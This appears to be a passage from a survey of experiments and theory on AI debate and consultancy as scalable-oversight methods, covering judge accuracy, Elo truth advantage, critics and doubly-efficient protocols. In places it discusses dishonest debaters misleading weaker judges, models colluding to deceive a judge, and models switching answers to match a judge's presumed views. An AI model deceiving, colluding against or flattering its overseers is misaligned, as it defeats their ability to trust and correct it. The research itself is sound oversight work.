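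A story is also the final authority on its own plot, but few real sources are the final authority on their subjects. If two models argue about a medical treatment and quote published trials, a checker can confirm that the quoted words appear in a paper, but not that the trial was sound. The judge would have to weigh the sources as well as the quotations, and none of these experiments tests whether a judge can do that.

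The checker can't help when the debaters' advantage over the judge doesn't come from a document. A model may know something from its training that it can't trace to any source, or may follow a proof that the judge can't. Khan and colleagues suggest other checks for other fields, such as simulators for mathematical arguments and experimental data for physics. The experiment closest to a setting with no such check is the one in which debaters could argue but not quote, and the judge did worst in that experiment.

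## Results when the judge saw everything but was less able

Debate has helped judges much less when they could read everything the debaters could and their only disadvantage was lower ability. When the judges couldn't see the story being debated, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. In the closed tasks that Kenton and colleagues added in 2024, debaters have nothing to quote, so they can offer only reasoning and remembered facts, which the judge has to check for itself. These tasks are closer to the use that debate's proponents have in mind, where a person can read an AI system's proof or program but can't follow it as well as the system can.

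### The 2024 results, judge by judge

On the closed tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Earlier studies had shown this only for the QuALITY stories. Some of the gain comes from assigning the consultant's side at random, which moves a trusting judge's accuracy towards 50%.

The comparison with a judge answering alone came out differently from judge to judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks | Explanation offered |
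|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse | too weak to learn much from a debate |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) | weaker than the debaters, so a fair test |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | weaker than the debaters, so a fair test |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse | same model as the debaters, so no gap to close |

On the image questions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, consultancy did worst, and debate did not differ significantly from the judge answering alone (p = 0.11). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Kenton and colleagues counted anything below 0.05 as significant.

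Kenton and colleagues set aside the weakest and strongest judges and concluded from the other two that debate helps a little or not at all. This reading is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and it gives no way to tell in advance which judges are too weak. It also depends heavily on the result for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges, so there is no obvious reason why debate should help only one of them. With four judges tested, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise GPT-3.5's p-value to about 0.15, which is not significant.

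Nor does the lack of a gap explain why debate made Gemini Pro 1.5 worse. A judge that ignored the debate would have done as well as it did alone, so the arguments must have talked it out of some correct answers. A judge that starts out mostly right has more to lose in this way. Let *r* be the share of questions it gets right alone, *c* the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that debate spoils. Debate then changes its accuracy by

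(1 − *r*)*c* − *rs*.

Gemini Pro 1.5 alone answered 84% of the closed questions correctly. If debate turned 5% of those right answers wrong, it would have to correct more than 26% of the originally wrong answers to keep accuracy at 84%. For a judge who starts at 50%, as judges who can't see the story roughly do, debate would have to correct only 5% to keep accuracy the same.

The judges' lack of practice at weighing two opposing cases could explain the loss too.

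### Rounds, prompts and answer order

Poor settings could have hidden a real benefit, so Kenton and colleagues changed them one at a time. Almost nothing helped.

As with the hidden texts, cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one made no significant difference. This counts against the 2018 proposal, which relies on debaters' replies to each other. Kenton and colleagues called the result a mildly negative sign, but thought trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds. Their 2026 training study gives this some support, as extra turns helped most with a weakened judge.

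They also had debaters write one draft per turn instead of picking the most persuasive of four. Accuracy did not fall substantially. They again counted this as a mildly negative result, because picking persuasive drafts is a stand-in for training.

Showing the judge six worked examples did not consistently improve results. Gemma 7B handled the longer prompts poorly and failed to give usable answers after debates on three of the tasks.

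Asking the judge to reason before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. This surprised Kenton and colleagues, who suggested that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, these judges did best when they deferred to the debaters, and deference is a weak basis for supervising them.

Accuracy did not change significantly when the debaters spoke in turn, which gives the second speaker the last word. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debate than in the other protocols. Running each question with the answers in both orders made the results slightly less variable but did not remove the bias or change average accuracy, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that putting the answers in random order is enough.

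### Reading the debates that failed

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, in which the strongest of the four judges, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer.

In a PrOntoQA puzzle, the honest side only has to point out where the wrong option conflicts with the premises. In 11 of the 12 failures, the judge made the logical error, and in the other, the honest side argued poorly. Kenton and colleagues noticed that the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw, but the judge had not acted on it.

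This is a problem for the theory behind debate, which assumes that a judge can settle the dispute once the debaters have narrowed it to a small enough point. When the judge got a logic puzzle wrong, the honest debater had usually argued adequately, whereas human judges of the hidden stories usually went wrong because the honest debater had quoted poorly.

The TruthfulQA failures were more varied:

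- In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer.
- In two, the honest debater argued badly.
- In two, the judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater steered it towards only part of the question.
- In one, the judge made a logical error.
- In one, nobody could have settled the matter without checking an outside source.

The failures on ambiguous questions reflect problems with the question set more than with debate, since a debate can't find the right answer to a question that has no clear one. The sample is also small and includes only failures, so it does not show how often a good rebuttal kept the judge from making a mistake.

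### Replacing the opponent with a critic

Two researchers at Palaestra Research, Elasky and Nakasako, reported mostly negative results in a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Instead of assigning each debater a side, they had a stronger model write a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, and in some formats a second copy wrote a rival solution. A smaller model from the same family then judged whether each solution was correct, and it could approve or reject both. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

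Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did as well or better when it saw only the solutions and no arguments.

The damage was worst when both solutions were wrong. On programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge approved wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates. When neither solution worked, the judge reached the right verdict in 11% of debates, compared with 62% of consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge that sees two confident debaters answering each other concludes that one of them must be right. The 2024 experiments could not have revealed this failure, because one side in them always had the correct answer.

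In May, the same researchers and a third co-author published a more favourable result in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In their debate setup, a critic reads a single solution, says whether it agrees, and explains why. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the solution's author defends it without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask the solver to work out the rule that turns one grid into another.

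In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added a set of mathematics problems. They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision (how many of the solutions that receive the verdict deserve it) with recall (how many of the solutions that deserve the verdict receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

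Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Unlike accuracy, it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
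| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
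| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy on five of the eight rows. Debate did less well against the solution alone. It was clearly ahead on the puzzles and on code with the larger Qwen models, and somewhat ahead on mathematics with the same models. For gpt-oss on mathematics, which they count among the five gains, debate only matched the solution alone, and it beat consultancy because the author's defence had made the judge worse.

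A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who gives the two verdicts more evenly, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five cases and by 1.5 points or less in the other three. A simpler prompt for the judge cut debate's advantage on code with the larger Qwen models from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 7.3.

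In the May paper, most of the gain from debate came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often after debate than after consultancy, and rejected correct solutions about equally often after both. This is the more useful improvement if the verdict serves as a training reward, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

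Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them isn't enough, since this was true of the critic in every pairing, including those that gained nothing. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. In the May pairings that benefited, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

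Both pairings that failed in May met neither condition, so the study can't show which condition matters. Elasky and colleagues treat the conditions as a hypothesis supported by five pairings. A developer would also need questions with known answers to find out whether a critic beats the judge, and these are scarce in the fields where oversight is hardest.

Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. In the three pairings from the code tests, the judge's recall was between 0.78 and 0.90 when the critic was right and between 0.47 and 0.56 when it was wrong. The critic is probably wrong more often on hard questions, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues say the judge is likely just accepting the critic's verdict without scrutiny. That is harmless if the critic is trying to be right, as it was in these experiments. The same commenter called the method a "scaffolded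 grader" and wanted to see a version with the two sides as adversaries.

Rebuttals again added almost nothing. In the pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single critique in 94% to 99% of cases. This agrees with the 2024 finding on rounds and is stronger evidence for an independent critique than for a debate.

The February and May results conflict less than they seem to. The February judges were small models, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing in the later tests either. The researchers also dropped the two-solution format, because debaters judged only on their own solutions had no incentive to engage with each other. They dropped the original programming benchmark because many of its answer labels were unreliable.

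### Letting the experts settle it between themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the experts should be opponents. They gave two different strong models graduate-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model defended its own answer for up to five turns. In the other condition, the models worked together to find the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer at any turn. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges.

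| Method | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both experts explain their answers separately | 57.0% |
| Experts try to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate's large apparent gain here comes mostly from the judge seeing the experts' answers. The judge alone had to choose among all the options, while the experts narrowed the choice to two, one of them correct. Guessing between those two would be right 50% of the time, and on average the judge did no better than that after a debate. It did worse with debates than with separate explanations, which suggests that the exchange made the choice harder.

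The collaborative method has a different weakness, in that its score of 62.1% mostly reflects how well the experts corrected each other rather than how well the judge supervised them. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607. Trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%, though a supervisor might not know which expert that is.

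Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason in good faith, and they warn that two models may agree on a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for the same reason in 2018. A judge that accepts nearly every answer the models agree on would not catch this error.

The collaborative method's advantage also depended on the judge. With one pair of experts, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to debate by 2.8 and 3.7 points for stronger ones. Like the results for Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B, this suggests that debate helps only a judge able to follow it.

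### People improved, but most model judges did not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and AI models as judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic that fitted the false statement. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

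In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). People who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the pooled debate and discussion groups. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

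This is the best evidence so far that people can gain from a debate when no text is hidden from them, but the effect is less certain than the title implies. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. At that size, 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it can't be distinguished from guessing between two answers. The group also started below 50%, and people who abandoned a mistaken belief and guessed would have improved too. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

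The model judges started much higher, and only one of the commercial models gained significantly:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

To make the models more like people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Results were again mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13.1% before a debate to 8.1% after it. The instructions told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may only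 have been following the first instruction.

### What might explain the different results

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge who is too weak can't use the arguments, and one nearly as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them. This fits the results for the four judges of 2024 well, but other results fit it less well. GPT-5.2 is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have gained less, but it improved and Sonnet 4 got worse. People presumably differed most from the debaters, and they improved too. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the size of the gap.

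A gap in ability on the particular task may matter more than a gap in general ability. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of one model, but alone Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%. The critic therefore had plenty to contribute, and the judge improved a good deal. By contrast, most of the model judges already knew the answers on Carro's topics.

Starting accuracy also explains part of the difference. People in Carro's debate experiment began at 41.3%, so debate had many errors to correct and few right answers to spoil. Most of the model judges began above 84%, where the break-even point is much higher. Gemma-3-4B does not fit this pattern, because it fell by almost 25 points although it started lower. It was probably one of the judges too weak to follow the arguments.

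The studies also use different baselines. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a judge choosing between two given answers. Elasky and colleagues used a judge grading a solution, Jiang and colleagues used a judge choosing among all the options, and Carro and colleagues used the same person's earlier opinion. By reported gains alone, Jiang's debates would rank among the most successful, although their judges did no better than chance at choosing between the experts.

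None of these studies shows how a weaker judge would fare against a debater determined to deceive it. Elasky's critic could agree whenever it liked, and Jiang's experts argued for answers they had reached themselves. Kenton's and Carro's debaters did have to defend wrong answers, but their developers had trained them to be honest. Researchers at New York University ran into this problem when they asked people who could not program to judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that they abandoned the project after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. If the debaters of 2024 argued just as poorly for wrong answers, the small benefit that GPT-3.5 got from debate might have disappeared against a more determined opponent.

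## What changes when the stronger model picks its answer or argues better

Outside an experiment, the stronger model would defend its own answer, which is usually right but sometimes wrong and convincing. Kenton and colleagues therefore studied how judges respond to answers the model chose itself. They also studied whether debaters who argue better help the judge or mislead it.

### The case for letting the model choose

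Roger designed open consultancy to train a model that may be trying to mislead its supervisors. During training, the model's reward is the judge's estimate of how likely its chosen answer is to be correct. After training, the model's choice is the final answer.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that letting a model choose which answer to defend can lead even a dishonest model to choose the truth. A model that wants the reward and knows how convincing the judge would find the best case for each answer will pick the true answer whenever the case for it is more convincing. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to beat a coin flip, so Roger sees little protection in choosing the side at random. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline because a consultant that has to defend an answer it would reject makes an artificially weak baseline.

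Roger also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose *t* averages ε and *f* averages −ε, and both vary from one argument to the next with a standard deviation of σ. A debate judge compares one argument from each side and is right with probability

Φ(√2 × ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is about 56%. A consultant who can't predict the random part does best by always defending the true answer, which is more convincing on average, so its choice is right every time.

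This result assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without a rival argument beside it. Roger calls his assumptions somewhat unrealistic, and one reply to his post rejects this one. A capable model could write a plausible case that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both and can accept only one. Roger granted that debate will probably work better for very capable systems, but thought it unclear when and on which tasks the difference begins to matter.

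His argument about calculation is harder to dismiss. Some questions can only be settled by a long computation whose result nobody can guess. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do that computation in front of the judge, because half the time it will support the opponent. A consultant who is free to choose a side can do the computation first and then defend the answer it gives.

Another reply proposed giving debate the same freedom. A model trained by debate would learn to choose the answer it expects to win with, then defend it against the next most likely winner. Roger agreed that this gives debate the benefits he had claimed for open consultancy. He still gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories once the consultant was trained with reinforcement learning, and a 50% chance that it would do so on the GPQA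 science questions. The 2024 experiments can't settle either prediction, because the DeepMind researchers prompted their models and did not train them.

### What judges did with the model's own answers

Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the multimodal ones. Kenton and colleagues then compared how often the judge agreed with the model in open consultancy and in open debate.

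On every type of task, judges sided with the model at least as often in consultancy as in debate, perhaps because a consultant has no opponent to challenge it. In consultancy, the model was about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, but also rejected a few more of its right ones.

Judges benefited from trusting the model because it was usually right. On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the closed tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

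An invented example shows how a protocol can lower accuracy and still give a better training signal. Suppose that the model is right on 84% of questions and that judges behave as follows:

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's answer when it is right | 95% | 88% |
| Judge rejects the model's answer when it is wrong | 20% | 45% |
| Judge accuracy | 83.0% | 81.1% |
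| Share of wrong answers that earn a reward | 80% | 55% |

The accuracy figures come from weighting the first two rows by how often the model is right and wrong:

consultancy: 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.830

debate: 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.45 = 0.811

Out of 1,000 answers, 160 are wrong. The consultancy judge rewards 128 of these, and the debate judge rewards 88. The debate judge also withholds the reward from 101 right answers, compared with 42 for the consultancy judge.

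What a model learns depends largely on how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one. In this example the difference is 15 points in consultancy (95% against 80%) and 33 points in debate (88% against 55%), so debate gives the model more than twice the incentive to be right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a similar measure: run each protocol twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for a false one, and take the difference between the model's two scores.

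In this example, a judge who accepted every answer would be right 84% of the time, more often than with either protocol, but would reward right and wrong answers equally. According to one of the replies to Roger, the early studies assigned sides at random partly because a useful protocol can look worse than no oversight when the model is usually right.

Which protocol is more accurate also depends on how often the model is right. With the invented acceptance rates, the two protocols are equally accurate when the model is right on about 78% of questions, and below that debate is better on accuracy too. Developers most need oversight on hard questions, where a model is likely to fall below such a threshold.

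The evidence that debate catches wrong answers comes from few questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose wrongly on about 46 of the 384 extractive questions, 102 of the 640 closed ones and 37 of the 128 with images. A catch rate of 45% measured on 102 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of debate's advantage could also come from making judges more suspicious in general, which would lead them to reject more wrong answers and more right ones. But the judges lost little accuracy on right answers and gained a lot on wrong ones, which suggests that the opponents' arguments also helped.

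Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, with assigned consultancy. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but did worse in open consultancy when it argued for a wrong one. The researchers suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, assigned consultancy overstates how often judges would notice a model's real mistakes.

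The published plots of the open protocols are versions that Kenton and colleagues corrected in July 2024, after a comment from Roger prompted them to look for errors in their code. The main change was higher judge accuracy in open consultancy, which made debate look worse by comparison.

A later experiment supports the idea that a judge who sees no opposing argument moves towards the consultant's view. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge from 92% to 75% when its instructions gave it a true belief about the topic, and raised it from 11% to 21% when they gave it a false one. Debate slightly raised accuracy for judges with a true belief, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and lowered it for those with a false one. An opponent seems to have protected judges who began with the right view, but it did not help those who began with the wrong one.

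### Rating the debaters

The hope behind debate is that better debaters make the judge more accurate, because skill helps the side with the truth more than it helps the liar. To test this, Kenton and colleagues gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess uses to rank players. The ratings predict how often one debater beats another:

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500)),

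where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time, and a lead of 300 points about 80%.

The researchers compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with the best-of-four drafting described earlier. They sampled 512 pairings, split equally among the sets of questions, and had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge them. They then calculated the ratings that best fitted the wins and losses. In a second calculation, they treated each debater as two players, one arguing for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The gap between those two ratings is the truth advantage, which measures how much easier it is for that debater to win with the correct answer.

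When two copies of one debater meet, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so the formula converts the debater's truth advantage directly into a predicted accuracy. A truth advantage of zero predicts 50%, however persuasive the debater is, and raising both copies' ratings by the same amount doesn't change the prediction.

All five debaters had a positive truth advantage, meaning the correct answer was easier to defend. On the extractive tasks, this advantage grew slightly as debaters got stronger, and the judge became more accurate. On the closed tasks there was no clear trend, and the debaters differed less in rating and in how accurate the judge was after hearing them. The researchers think the judge depends more on the debaters when only they can read the text. On closed tasks, some of the truth advantage must come from the judge's own knowledge, since the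 judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, would often favour the correct answer without reading any arguments.

Overall, stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only modestly. Khan and colleagues had found a clearer and more consistent improvement on QuALITY, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that this finding may not carry over well to other tasks. They called their own result weakly positive and acknowledged that one might have hoped for more.

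Another limit is that the ratings come from debates with a single round of opening arguments, so they measure how well a debater states a case but not how well it refutes one. The judge may also have been biased. GPT-3.5 got a lower rating than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculated that Gemini judges prefer arguments written by Gemini models.

Choosing the best of four drafts seems to have increased Gemini Pro 1.5's persuasiveness rating, but it did not significantly increase judge accuracy. The formula predicts this if drafting helps the dishonest side as much as the honest one. The selection was also fairly mild. The best of four random drafts ranks on average at about the 80th percentile of what a model would write, compared with about the 94th for the best of 16, the number Khan and colleagues used.

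Even a modest improvement contrasts with what happens when a lone consultant gets stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier finding that judges agree more with stronger consultants, and so become less accurate when the consultant's side is random. In the 2025 study itself, people judged the arguments of a consultant that had picked its own side.

### When the judge falls further behind

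Those ratings came from tests that varied the debaters and kept the judge fixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They gave each model a rating for general ability and another for its skill at a particular oversight game. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The debate game was based on the DeepMind set-up, and the judge won by picking the correct answer. It used 20 questions from each of four of the same question sets.

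On TruthfulQA, models with more general ability were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at defeating the judge. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ neither side's skill changed much with general ability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a good judge may stay effective against extremely persuasive models. They also say a flat line for debaters is expected in an adversarial game, since a stronger model argues better on both sides. But the flat line also means that stronger debaters did not help the judge. In this respect the result resembles DeepMind's closed tasks more than Khan's stories.

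Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points above the overseer in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For debate, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success.

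Debate's 51.7% was far above the other three games, which ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, but the comparison makes debate look better than it is. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At 51.7%, the judge does barely better than guessing.

The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the debate experiments spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no judge faced debaters 400 points stronger. The researchers extended the fitted lines, assuming the trends would continue. They also assumed that both debaters argue in earnest, and warned that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

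### Debaters who believe what they argue

A debater defending a wrong answer may not be lying. Gemini Pro 1.5 got 16% of the closed questions wrong, and on those the debater assigned the wrong answer was defending what the model would have said itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate the effect of belief from the effect of truth by using moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, which have no agreed answer.

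To find out what four models believed, the researchers asked each one 300 questions five times, and then again in different words. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they had given earlier.

Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have already agreed with the debaters. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it, and the researchers concluded that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. If models with similar training share many opinions, a debater that argues for its own belief will often be arguing for the judge's belief too.

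Another result fits this explanation. The researchers asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments without telling it which ones matched the debater's beliefs, and it rated those that went against the beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

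If models argue worse for answers they do not believe, open debate has a weakness in the cases that matter most, when the model chooses a wrong answer. Its opponent, a copy of the same model, then has to defend a correct answer it does not believe. Judges in the 2024 study still caught many of these errors, but they might have caught more if the opponent had believed the correct answer.

Belief also matters when a model can choose its side. Carro and colleagues described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the judge's presumed opinion, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before a consultancy than before a debate, and the two OpenAI models did the reverse. Such switching is a problem for Roger's proposal to reward a consultant for picking the most convincing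 answer, because that answer may be the one the judge already holds. The open protocols of 2024 could not reveal this behaviour, since Gemini Pro 1.5 had given its answers to direct questions, without a judge to persuade.

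## Debate protocols that need little work from the judge and the honest side

The experiments with language models took simple debate rules as given and measured how often judges reached the right answer. Theorists instead assume that the side with the correct answer plays well, and look for rules under which it can always win. The 2018 theorem was the first such result, but it assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The doubly-efficient protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented in 2023 limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

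### Human judgement as an oracle

The model starts with a set of instructions, M, for reaching a yes-or-no answer, such as "Check each clause of this contract against the client's requirements." M is a program that takes a question x of length n, runs for T steps and uses S units of memory. Some steps need a person's judgement, and nobody can write code for them. At these steps M sends a question of length l to an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no. The oracle stands for human judgement and for anything else that M can query but not look inside, such as a search result or a camera reading.

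The correct answer to x is, by definition, whatever M outputs when the oracle answers all its questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate therefore treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If people would wrongly approve a clause, approving it is correct in this model. Theorems in these analyses can guarantee at most the verdict people would reach if they had time to make every judgement themselves, including their mistakes.

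The black box is also why there are two debaters. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful, untrusted prover by questioning it. But the methods behind that result require the full code of the computation, and in general they fail when the computation uses a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make efficient checking possible again by having two provers compete.

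The transcript records M's run as a string of T bits, with one bit for each step and the answer at the end. For a language model that follows written instructions, it is the text the model writes as it works. An ordinary step depends on only a few earlier bits. A step that consults the oracle depends on the bits that make up the question, at most l of them.

### Three costs and two guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by three costs:

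- the time an honest debater needs
- the time the judge needs
- the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle

The debaters and the judge can all consult the oracle. When a debater does, the model uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say, but when the judge does, a person actually answers. The third quantity to keep low is therefore the number of human judgements that each training example requires.

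A protocol must also give two guarantees. Suppose debater A claims that the answer is yes and debater B disputes it.

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, an honest A gets the judge to accept with probability at least *c*, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability that the judge accepts at or below *s*, whatever A does.

The definition requires *c* to be above ½ and *s* below it. In both cases the dishonest side may use unlimited computing, while the honest side must stay within its time limit. The definition thus expresses the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying in a form that can be proved or disproved. It also matters for training by self-play, because the debater with the correct answer can always win more often than not.

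A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater's time is polynomial in the length of the question and the judge's time is at most proportional to n and l. The number of human judgements should also grow more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally stay constant.

### Finding the faulty step

The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. A, who claims that M answers yes, writes out the whole transcript.
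2. B names one step that A got wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and carries out that one step, asking a person if it calls for judgement. If A's entry is right, A wins. If it is wrong, B wins.

If A is honest, its transcript has no mistakes, so B loses whichever step it points to. If A's final answer is false, its transcript must differ somewhere from the true one. At the first difference, every earlier entry is correct, so that step must be wrong. B can find it by running M once and comparing the two transcripts. This takes B the same amount of work however much computation A spent disguising the error.

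The debaters take O(T log T) steps, the judge takes O(l log T) steps, and the protocol makes O(1) oracle queries. O(·) means "at most proportional to", so O(1) is a fixed number, in this case one. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in a transcript of length T.

This protocol relies on cross-examination, a rule that Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. It lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. This is easy to do with a language model by deleting the earlier messages from its context and asking again.

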